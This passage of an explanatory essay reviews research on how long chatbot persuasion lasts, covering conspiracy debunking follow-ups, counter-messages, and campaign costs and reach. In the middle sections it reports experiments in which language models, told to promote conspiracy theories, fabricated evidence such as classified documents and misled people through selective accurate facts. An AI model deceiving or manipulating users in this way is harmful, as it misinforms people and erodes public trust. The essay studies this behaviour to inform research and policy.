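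The two methods give similar figures, so a reasonable best guess is that a quarter to a third of the shift remained. The evidence that any of it remained is weaker than Vargiu and Nai suggest in their commentary, which cites the one-third figure against the criticism that such shifts are volatile and inconsequential. When Lin and colleagues looked at intended votes instead of the preference scale, the randomised groups still differed by 3 percentage points in intention to vote for Harris, but not at all in intention to vote for Trump.

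*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points. One to two months later, the researchers asked participants about different events or about conspiracies in general, so the follow-ups measure whether doubt spread to other beliefs, not whether the original change lasted.

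The results were mixed. After the second attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed the first one with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden. After Kirk's death, the conversation made no significant difference to beliefs about a later shooting at a church in Michigan. The randomised estimate was a reduction of 0.5 points, with a margin of error from a reduction of 3.3 to an increase of 2.4. In a persistence analysis of the same answers, 12 percent of the initial 7-point change had carried over, which is less than 1 point and so compatible with the randomised estimate.

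The Kirk follow-up also shows that dropout can affect a finding. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower among people who had talked to the debunking chatbot, which was barely significant. After the researchers adjusted for who had come back, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

### How solid the conspiracy result is

Costello, Pennycook and Rand estimated that belief in the conspiracy theories changed by only 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the follow-up two months later. The margin of error excludes a change of more than about 2.3 points, and even a rise of that size would have undone only a seventh of the conversation's effect.

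*Science*, which published the article, has since issued an expression of concern, a formal warning of possible problems with a paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that problems in the public dataset made some published values hard to reproduce. The researchers say their reanalysis upholds the findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Correction files were added to the public dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September 2026. Its description now lists 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original article. The figures of 16.8 and 12.7 points predate this correction.

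Other experiments support the immediate effect, though usually at a smaller size, but repeating that effect does not confirm that it lasts. A second experiment in the 2024 article found a reduction of 12.3 points, and a third, with less attentive participants, found 11.0. Costello and colleagues later found in *Just the Facts* that the effect held up under most of the changes they made to the conversations. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations work even when people think the AI is human.

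The closest independent check on that comes from Corbett and Tangen, who adapted the same survey for myths about psychology. After two months, people who had talked to their AI tutor still believed the myth less than people who had chatted about something unrelated, but the tutor's advantage over a textbook passage had disappeared. Corbett and Tangen conclude that brief conversations need reinforcement for their benefits to last.

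### Chats fade much like other messages

The follow-ups give little support to the idea that belief change lasts longer when people put their own thoughts into words in a conversation than when they only watch or read a message. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, people kept 57 percent of the chatbot's effect and 56 percent of the effect of the teacher's video, which invited no reply.

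The effect of Rick Perry's television advertisements in Texas disappeared within a week, and early canvassing in Ohio had no measurable effect by the end of the campaign, while the chatbot effect was still visible after five weeks. The survey setting or the choice of subject explains this contrast better than conversation does, because the effect of the teacher's video lasted just as long as the effect of the chat.

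In Hackenburg and colleagues' September 2026 follow-up, the AI's advantage over human persuaders also shrank, from 5.6 points right after the conversations to 1.5 points five to ten months later. They could no longer detect the humans' effect, while the AI's was still just above zero. This doesn't show that people forget human arguments faster, because the margin of error for the humans' effect runs up to 1.9 points. That would be 26 percent of their original effect, while the AI retained 14 percent of its own.

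In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 after about four and a half months and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 pence in the first decision. In the second, the estimate was 1.4 pence and the upper end of its margin of error was 5.0 pence, so at least two-thirds of the lead had probably gone.

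However, the charity had already received the first donation. A short-lived effect is enough to influence a single decision if the conversation comes just before it. Whether the effect lasts ten months hardly matters for a petition, purchase or vote the next day, but it matters much more for opinions meant to last a whole campaign.

### Forgetting, or hearing the other side

Belief change could fade because people meet counter-messages after the chat or because they forget. The experiments in the first table randomised what people heard during the session but did not control what they heard in the following weeks, so they show how much of the effect disappeared but not why.

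Counter-messages after the chat reach both the treatment and control groups, as a rival's advertising does in a campaign experiment, so they narrow the gap only if they affect the two groups differently. The invented numbers below show average support for a policy after a chatbot has argued for it.

| Situation | Comparison group | Chatbot group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the chat | 50 | 60 | 10 |
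| A month later, if hostile news lowers everyone's support equally | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| A month later, if hostile news has more effect on people the chatbot persuaded | 45 | 49 | 4 |
| A month later, if favourable news tells the comparison group what the others already know | 56 | 60 | 4 |
| A month later, if people forget and hear nothing new | 50 | 54 | 4 |

Retention is 40 percent in each of the last three rows, but for different reasons. Hostile news might have more effect on the chatbot group because it exposes a false claim that only this group had heard. Favourable news raises the comparison group, which shrinks the measured effect even if nobody in the chatbot group has lost any of the belief change. The same thing may have happened with the early canvassing that Kalla and Broockman studied.

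Researchers could rule out some of these explanations by publishing each group's average at each date as well as the gap between the groups. If the comparison group's average has risen, for instance, favourable news is a likely cause. But the averages would not distinguish forgetting from a rebuttal aimed only at the chatbot's own claims, because both would leave the comparison group at 50.

Part of the immediate effect may also never have been a real change of mind. Participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, or be agreeable after a pleasant chat. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that persists for months is hard to explain in this way. That is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points were real, but the 11 points that disappeared could still have come from such responses.

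In Zaller's model, belief change can fade even without a rival, as the chatbot's arguments become less salient. The Waterloo thesis partially tests this. Participants who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. People may keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it. It is unclear whether vivid memory helped cause the attitude change, because a conversation may be more memorable when it changes someone's mind.

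The donation experiment is the best evidence that an effect can fade even when nobody argues the other side. Few participants are likely to have heard a case against giving to Save the Children in the months before the follow-up, so forgetting could plausibly explain why the effect disappeared. It may also have disappeared because people who had already given felt they had done their share.

### Does later support keep debunking alive?

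One explanation for why debunking lasts is that people keep encountering the same correction after the chat ends. Someone who has just given up the idea that the Moon landings were staged will find that encyclopedias, newspapers and most acquaintances agree with the chatbot. This would also explain why political persuasion fades, since someone who has just come to support a higher minimum wage will soon meet people who think it destroys jobs.

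The highest and lowest retention rates fit the idea that belief change fades when people hear opposing arguments. Retention was close to 100 percent for conspiracy theories and between a quarter and a third for the choice between Harris and Trump, about which Americans heard both sides daily. The results in between fit less well. Immigration is among the most bitterly contested subjects in American politics, yet people kept 57 percent of the chatbot's effect after five weeks. In the 2025 British experiments, retention was only 36 to 42 percent after a month, though the average person presumably hears little about many of the 707 issues covered. Differences between the countries, models and participants could explain this, but so could a cause of fading unrelated to opposing arguments.

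Conspiracy believers are also hard to fit into the explanation, because they don't all rely on encyclopedias and newspapers. After the experiment, many probably went back to the podcasts, forums and friends they had learned their theory from, so they may have heard plenty of messages contradicting the chatbot over the following two months. But the conversations also shifted people's intentions about conspiracy-related behaviour, so some may have changed what they read or whom they listened to.

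Another explanation is that people can reuse a factual correction. Someone who learns why a steel tower can collapse in a fire without explosives can give that answer the next time the point comes up. An argument about the minimum wage more often changes how much weight a person gives to different considerations, and the next vivid story can reverse that change. On this view, the effect of debunking would last even if nobody mentioned the subject again.

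A less likely explanation is that correcting particular beliefs teaches people to recognise falsehoods for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged true and false items over four weeks, sometimes with an AI's help. They were much more accurate with that help, but when they then judged new items alone, their accuracy declined from week to week.

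The results on psychology myths fit both remaining explanations, because the corrections were factual and teachers or articles might later have repeated them. Testing how long false beliefs last would distinguish the two. If debunking lasts because of outside support, a chatbot that talks people into a conspiracy theory should have only a brief effect, since most later sources would contradict it. If debunking lasts because people have a ready answer, the false belief might last as long as a true one. But that test would leave people misinformed for weeks, which is a good reason not to run it. Researchers could instead correct mistaken beliefs on two kinds of subject, those constantly in the news and those people are unlikely to come across again, and check which corrections remain after two months.

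## What happens when counter-messages arrive afterwards

In the follow-up studies on lasting belief change, researchers did not control what participants heard after the chat. Thomas Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues did, though only for the next few minutes, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They had one chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory and a second chatbot correct it. Participants' belief in the theory rose after the first chatbot's argument, then fell below its starting level after the correction. A counter-message can thus undo the effect of a private chat, at least under favourable conditions. There is much less evidence that such messages reach chatbot users.

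### Talking people into a theory and out again

The researchers call an AI's attempt to promote a conspiracy theory "bunking", the opposite of debunking. They ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued, which excluded firm believers and sceptics. A random half talked to a chatbot that argued for the theory, and the other half talked to one that argued against it. In every experiment but the third, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

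One participant started out 49 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot described classified documents and laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air. The participant ended the conversation 99 percent sure and wanted people to "stand up" and demand that the spraying stop.

Everyone who had talked to a bunking chatbot then went through a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they had probably seen false claims. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first chatbot's instructions. Its task was to find and rebut each false claim.

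The table shows how far average belief was from its starting level at each stage of the first two experiments, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

| What participants had gone through | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | Ordinary GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| Bunking | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Bunking, then the correction | About −6 | −3.2 |

In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points from its level after bunking. (An earlier version of the article reported 17.7 points.) Debunking lowered belief by only about 12 points among people who had heard nothing beforehand. The larger drop is unsurprising because belief had further to fall after bunking, and participants had just learned that a chatbot had probably misled them.

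The researchers stress that the correction more than undid the bunking. But the table also shows that people who had gone through both conversations still believed the theory more than people who had only heard the case against it, by about 6 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Some of the false case may have continued to affect their thinking, as psychologists have often found with retracted claims, a pattern they call the continued influence effect. However, the gap may also be explained by a difference between the chatbots, since the correcting one only had to answer particular claims, while the debunking one could attack the whole theory.

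In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. This time, people in the debunking group also had a corrective conversation. The correction again reversed the effect of bunking but left the effect of debunking in place, so participants were not simply siding with whichever chatbot had spoken last. The correcting model was looking for false claims, which does little to weaken an argument that contains few of them. It may also have been biased against conspiracy theories.

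### Misleading people with accurate claims

A correction that targets false claims can work only if there are false claims to correct. In the third experiment, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and the effect of bunking fell by about two-thirds.

In 14.8 percent of the bunking conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory. Often it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against it, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. In the other 85.2 percent, bunking kept 64 percent of the 11.9 points it had achieved without the restriction, or about 7.6. The average effect was therefore roughly

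0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

Debunking worked as well in the third experiment as it had before. The comparison is loose because it is between separate experiments, and participants in the third were about eleven years younger on average. The researchers also label all of the third experiment's results exploratory because they had not registered it separately in advance.

The remaining 7.6 points would be hard for an opponent to counter. The chatbot could no longer fabricate evidence, but it could stress suggestive facts and leave out their context, which researchers call paltering. A fact-checker who goes through such a conversation claim by claim may find nothing false. Even when the model had no safeguards, the researchers' fact-check rated only about 27 percent of its claims in favour of a theory as false, and to counter the rest, an opponent has to know what the chatbot left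 out.

### Why this correction was a best case

Almost everything about the correction favoured success. It came within minutes, before participants had repeated the claims to anyone or built other opinions on them. It was a compulsory part of the study, so participants didn't have to seek it out. The second chatbot had the transcript, so it could answer the specific claims the first one had made, including invented ones that no outsider would have thought to rebut.

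Participants had also just read an admission that the first chatbot might have deceived them, which may have mattered as much as the rebuttal. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a full disclosure before the conversation halved the chatbot's effect, and an admission afterwards might work similarly. Every participant in the bunking groups received both the admission and the rebuttal, so the experiments cannot separate their effects. Researchers could randomly assign one group to receive only the admission and another only the rebuttal, measure belief, and then give each group the part it missed. Outside the laboratory, any rebuttal would usually have to work without an admission, because a campaign that has misled voters is unlikely to tell them.

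The participants were fairly easy to correct, since they had been unsure about the theory and had held their new belief for only a few minutes. Researchers also measured belief right after the correction. The correction's effect may fade, like other effects of chatbot conversations, and if it fades faster than the effect of the false claims, belief could rise again.

A user misled by a chatbot may see no reason to look for a correction. In the first two experiments, people rated the bunking chatbot as more collaborative than the debunking one, and said it gave stronger arguments and more new information. They rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among people who had heard the false case.

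### Counter-messages after doorstep visits and news articles

Older experiments on human and media persuasion used counter-messages more like the ones people encounter in daily life, with no tailoring to a particular conversation and no confession attached. The first message's effect survived in some of these experiments and nearly disappeared in others.

The effect of canvassing conversations survived later counter-messages in Miami-Dade County, Florida, which had banned discrimination against transgender people. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) followed 501 voters who had come to the door when canvassers visited. Canvassers talked to some of them for about ten minutes and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. They talked to a randomly chosen comparison group about recycling.

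Six weeks after the visits, average support for the law was 0.36 points higher among voters who had discussed transgender people than in the comparison group, on a scale from −3 to 3. That gap is 6% of the scale's range. The researchers then showed everyone an attack advertisement from a real campaign against a similar law elsewhere and asked again. Support fell in both groups, but a gap of 0.40 points remained. By three months, the advertisement's effect had worn off and the gap was 0.30 points.

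Voters who had received a visit became less favourable to the law after seeing the advertisement, but they remained more favourable than they would have been without the visit. The advertisement did not detectably reduce the canvassers' effect. Later advertising might similarly leave a chatbot's influence intact.

The evidence for this is not very strong. The gaps measured after the advertisement were statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one. Two earlier surveys had found no difference in support for the law, and a difference appeared only after the researchers defined "transgender" in the question. The canvassers had also shown voters a video with arguments from both sides, so the advertisement may have told them little they had not already heard. A chatbot that mentions the opposing case, even to dismiss it, could prepare its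 users for later counter-messages in a similar way.

In an experiment on climate change, general counter-messages did far more damage. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) describes a four-round survey of Americans that randomised the media content about climate change they saw. In the last round, 2,898 people took part. Because the researchers controlled what people read after the first message, they could separate fading over time from the effect of contradiction. Coverage of climate science made people's beliefs more accurate, but the gain faded, and articles casting doubt on the science "all but eliminated" it, according to *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, a release from IDDP, the university institute that funded the work.

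The later messages in that experiment were less accurate than the earlier ones. Competing messages can therefore undo a true belief as well as a false one, and someone a chatbot has talked out of a climate myth might believe it again after reading a newspaper column. The correction in the bunking experiments did not change the effect of debunking, but the correcting chatbot's job was to find falsehoods. A columnist who wants to cast doubt on climate science can use whichever arguments work best.

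### First word or last word

Timing might explain part of the difference between these results. The framing experiments by Chong and Druckman described earlier gave people competing messages together. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman spread opposing messages over time and found that people often formed different opinions than when they received both at once. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Those who processed the information more deliberately held steadier opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

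Chong and Druckman's later paper, *Counter-Framing Effects*, similarly reports that people who are motivated to form strong opinions from the first message tend to defend those opinions against later ones. If they remember their conclusion but have forgotten the reasons for it, an opponent who attacks those reasons will do little to change their minds.

This could help explain why the effect of the Miami visits survived the advertisement. The canvassers asked voters to explain their views and then to describe whether the exercise had changed their minds, both of which encourage careful thought. Chatbot users do some of this too when they type out their reasons and respond to objections. If that leads them to form firm opinions, a counter-message a month later may have little effect. If they instead behave like most of the people in Chong and Druckman's 2010 experiments, the same message should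 work well, though less of the chatbot's effect would remain to be undone.

The evidence on chatbots slightly favours the second possibility. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect faded as much as a video's, which suggests that the conversation had not produced unusually firm opinions. A direct test would give a random half of participants a counter-message some weeks after a political chat.

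### Talking it over with other people

Counter-messages also come from friends, relatives and colleagues. In a 2003 article, *Framing and Deliberation*, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read one of two articles on campaign finance reform, each stressing a different consideration. Some participants then discussed the subject in small groups. The article's effect on their opinions lasted through the discussion if everyone in the group had read the same one, but disappeared if the group included readers of both.

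Talking to other people therefore restores competition only if they say something different from what the chatbot said. A voter who discusses a tax reform with a colleague may hear a good objection to the chatbot's case, but a colleague who has asked the same chatbot may only repeat its answer.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student first discussed the question with a chatbot that agreed with them, disagreed with them or offered arguments on both sides. They then discussed it in writing with a human research assistant, who used scripted arguments to disagree with them before gradually working towards a consensus.

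Students whose chatbot had agreed with them were not more hostile to the human assistant who disagreed with them. They expressed agreement in 49 percent of their exchanges with the assistant, compared with 31 percent among students whose chatbot had argued against them. All the groups expressed disagreement about equally often. This is mildly reassuring, since a chatbot that flatters its users might make other people's objections less welcome. But students could agree politely without changing their minds. Song and colleagues measured opinions only before and after the chatbot conversation, and the human discussion had to end in consensus, so the experiment does not show whether the assistant undid any of the chatbot's influence.

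### What users look at after the chat

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users, or roughly one adult in five, search for information with them, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Most of them presumably also hear about politics from television, social media or other people, but the figures do not show how often these sources cover the subject of a particular chat.

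They also don't show how often users check an answer. Data on web searches suggest that few people follow a citation once they have read a summary. When Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, people who saw an AI summary above their Google results clicked a link inside it on about 1 percent of those visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits when no summary appeared. People in a long conversation with a chatbot might be more curious than people making a quick search, and habits may have changed since 2025. Still, citations are not a reliable way to bring the other side's case to many users.

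Asking a second chatbot takes less effort than reading a source. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia spread. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots handled the questions surprisingly well. NPR advises more caution with the AI summaries at the top of search results, depending on the product.

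Results were much worse in another test, in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. By Forum AI's standards, 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

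The two tests measured different abilities, since a chatbot can get a detail wrong in an answer about an election and still recognise a false story that is already circulating. A user who asks a second chatbot about a well-known falsehood therefore has a good chance of learning that it is false. That is probably less likely if the first chatbot invented the claim during the conversation, because nobody will have published a rebuttal for the second one to find.

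### Claims that opponents never see

To answer a specific claim, an opponent must know that someone made it, find out who heard it and reach those people while their opinion still matters. This is fairly easy with a television advertisement, because the rival campaign can watch it and buy time on the same channels.

Targeted online advertising made it harder for rivals to reply. Political advertisers on Facebook could once show a message to selected users without anyone else being able to look it up. The official Leave campaign used such advertisements during Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The public saw a large collection of them only in July 2018, when a parliamentary committee published material it had obtained from Facebook. Any misleading claims in them had by then gone publicly unanswered for two years after the vote. Facebook opened a searchable archive of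 political advertisements in 2018, which lets journalists and rival campaigns see which ones voters are shown.

An archive suits advertisements because each one is a fixed text or video that goes to many people, but a chatbot writes new text for every user. To check the accuracy of what the chatbot said in the first three bunking experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had to process 95,707 claims made to 2,724 people. They had complete transcripts and automated the work. An opposing campaign has no transcripts, and publishing the transcripts would reveal what users had written in private.

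Outsiders can question a chatbot themselves, but they may not get the answers other people get. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes research by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III on chatbots as a source of information about political races. The researchers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

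Campaigns seem to know even less. Six months before the American elections of November 2026, the news outlet NOTUS reported that most political operatives in both parties had no idea what chatbots would tell voters who asked whom to vote for, or what to do about answers they didn't like. Those chatbots were open to anyone, and one that a rival campaign set up for selected voters would be even harder to monitor.

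A campaign could create a partial equivalent of the advertising archive by publishing the instructions it gives its chatbot, much as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed such instructions to their participants. If outsiders could also use the chatbot, opponents could talk to it many times and learn its usual arguments, though they would still miss anything it invented for one user.

### Answering the conclusion instead of the claim

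Opponents can argue against a chatbot's conclusion without knowing what the chatbot said. A chatbot may persuade a voter to support a flat tax with arguments that nobody else will ever see, but the flat tax itself is a public issue. If it becomes prominent in an election, the voter will probably hear the case against it.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose opponents learn of 10 percent of the false claims that a chatbot makes, and their rebuttals reach 30 percent of the people who heard those claims. An exact rebuttal then reaches only 3 percent of cases (0.10 × 0.30). A general argument against the conclusion does not depend on discovering the claim, so it could reach all 30 percent. If an exact rebuttal lowers belief by 19 points and a general argument by only 4, the average reductions are:

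- exact rebuttal: 0.03 × 19 ≈ 0.6 points
- general argument: 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 points

With these numbers, the general argument does twice as much good despite being much weaker. The 19 points are also a favorable estimate for the exact rebuttal, because they come from a correction that was immediate and included an admission of deceit.

General counter-messages have weaknesses too. In Miami, the attack advertisement lowered support in both groups but left the canvassers' effect in place. General arguments also don't address invented evidence. If a chatbot has told someone about a secret government memo, a speaker who never mentions it may seem uninformed or evasive. This is less of a problem when the chatbot repeats arguments that have been public for years, because replies to them are probably public too.

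Opponents may also be able to get their case into the conversation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), campaign strategists have begun publishing more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points, hoping for more favourable answers. A voter who asks an ordinary assistant about one candidate might then read the rival's arguments as well. This only works if the assistant uses such material, and a campaign's own chatbot doesn't have to.

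It also works better for some candidates than for others. According to the same article, current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. In a contest for a minor local office, there may be hardly any opposing material for a chatbot to find or for a voter to come across later. Later competition is therefore most likely on subjects that people already argue about in public, where voters are also most likely to have heard both sides before the chat.

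### Beliefs that people keep to themselves

People can also expose a chatbot's claims to counter-arguments by repeating them to others. In the fourth experiment on conspiracy theories, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not ask them to publish anything. Five language models scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (in favour).

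Bunking had little effect on what people said they would share. The proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory rose by about 9 percentage points after conversations with Claude and Grok, and by about 4 after conversations with Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from zero. The proportion fell by about 21 points after conversations with GPT-5.2, which usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it. Debunking had a large effect. Across the four models, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by about 24 points, and the proportion willing to share one against it rose by about 22.

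The difference remained when the researchers counted only conversations in which the model had followed its instructions. Debunking then changed posting about three times as much as bunking did, although the two changed belief by similar amounts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing something that may be false because it could damage their reputation. They infer that debunking may have an advantage in public even where it has none in private, for instance if chatbots on both sides compete online.

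When people do not repeat a chatbot's false claims, others are less likely to hear them second-hand, but those who talked to the chatbot may also be less likely to be corrected. Friends and fact-checkers cannot answer a claim that nobody repeats. In Druckman and Nelson's experiment, discussion removed the articles' effects only because people with different information were talking about the same subject. Someone who half believes a theory and never mentions it misses that chance of correction, but can still act on the belief in private, for example by refusing a vaccine or voting for a candidate who endorses the theory.

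People might tell a friend about a belief they would never post publicly. Ordinary political opinions are also less embarrassing than conspiracy theories. A voter who now supports a tax cut may readily post about it, and other users can then object.

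## Ordinary and prolonged use outside paid studies

The chatbot experiments described so far mostly recruited people who had agreed to take part, usually for a fee. In ordinary life, a persuader must first get the conversation started, and people can leave it, change the subject or never mention politics. The absence of a rival speaker in a campaign's chatbot conversations doesn't help the campaign persuade people who ignore the chatbot.

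### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary advertising, including the cost of getting that voter's attention. The journal version gives $48 to $75, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* The researchers measured opinions, not votes, so a "persuaded voter" here is one more person who supports lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants.

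The calculation divides the price of one exposure by the share of exposed people who change sides:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure / share persuaded

The researchers tried three ways to recruit people for the chatbot. They assumed 5 percent would be persuaded, roughly the effect on the tuition question five weeks after the conversation.

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost of one conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
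|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms, offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid survey service | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the chatbot cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Almost all the money went on finding people and paying them.

The advertising figure is based on YouTube videos that viewers cannot skip. Campaign professionals estimate that these cost about $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each. In the survey experiment, the video's effect after five weeks was also about 5 percentage points, but the researchers assumed that only 1 percent of that effect would occur in real life. That is 0.05 percentage points, or a proportion of 0.0005, and $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

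So the comparison assumes that, outside the survey, a chatbot keeps all of its experimental effect while a video keeps only 1 percent, the lowest answer in the expert survey described earlier. With the median answer of 14 percent, a persuaded voter would cost about $7 by video, far less than by chatbot. Even at 1 percent, Google's own prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings would bring the cost by video down to between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues chose the low figure because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They also acknowledge they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people from Prolific engaged with it more readily than people from Meta.

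Newer models point to a lower cost. In the benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in 2026, chatbots raised support for the same tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points right after the conversation, compared with about 13 for the chatbot used in the cost estimate. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the chatbot's cost would fall to roughly $31 to $47, still well above $7.

Reaching many people is harder than one would expect from the prices. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (0.9 percent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 persuaded voters if all of them took part. The researchers calculated that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would yield 57,000 persuaded voters, and a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million viewers would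 yield 21,000. Per million people reached, the chatbot would persuade about 440 voters and the video 500. Using the experts' median instead of the 1 percent raises the video's figure to 7,000 per million.

The estimate is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade, but better evidence that few people accept an invitation to discuss politics with a chatbot, even for a dollar.

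### Why reach may matter more than skill

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on online messages in general, explains why reach matters. Reach and persuasiveness count equally towards a message's total effect in principle, but in practice reach varies far more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. A chatbot ten times as persuasive as an ordinary message would still have less total effect if the message reached a hundred times as many people.

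Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that being persuasive is the easy part, getting attention is difficult, and changing an existing view is harder still. The experiments give less support to the last claim, since many participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) asks why AI persuasion's influence is so hard to find if any campaign or intelligence agency can now rent a persuader better than a champion debater. Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants volunteer their attention, read long and dense replies, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Tadepalli also suspects that people who sign up hold their beliefs weakly. That may be true of many policy questions, but participants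 in the debunking experiments had named a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief in it still fell.

The evidence is against another possible explanation, that chatbots change only survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, again among people for whom researchers had arranged the chatbot conversations.

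### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can text voters first instead of waiting for them to open a chat. A growing number did this with AI before the American elections of November 2026, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. They gave a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters, then let it hold thousands of text conversations a day. The programs recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to block data centres that local people had not agreed to. He said that using AI for texting was probably the most complicated decision of the campaign.

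Tadepalli, citing CBS, reports that 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted responded, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that means 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. If the chatbot won over 5 in every 100 people who replied, the campaign would gain 85 votes, or less than a tenth of a percentage point among the voters it contacted. Even that rate is generous, because many of those who replied may have been supporters already. The gain could decide a very close race, and the texts are presumably cheap, but the effect is much smaller than those in the experiments.

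Tadepalli's evidence from the election as a whole is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, and the polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that effective AI persuasion would have produced a late swing towards the Republicans. But voters cannot question or argue with an advertisement, even one made with AI, so the failure of these advertisements is weak evidence about conversations. Polls also go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point miss in one direction could easily hide a small effect in the other.

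Foreign propaganda shows the attention problem more clearly. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used ChatGPT described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The operations could produce as much text as they liked, but they never found an audience to test it on.

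### The assistants people already use

People already talk to chatbots of their own accord, which is a good reply to the argument about exposure. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six of the main services in March 2025, and use has grown since. Whoever controlled what one of those assistants told people about a tax reform could reach its users without buying an advertisement or paying anybody.

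Developers have that control, and governments that can put pressure on them may have it too, but campaigns don't. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is sceptical of most fears about AI and public opinion, and predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news. Yet it names state control over AI development as one of the more serious dangers, because a regime could build its preferred account of events into the technology.

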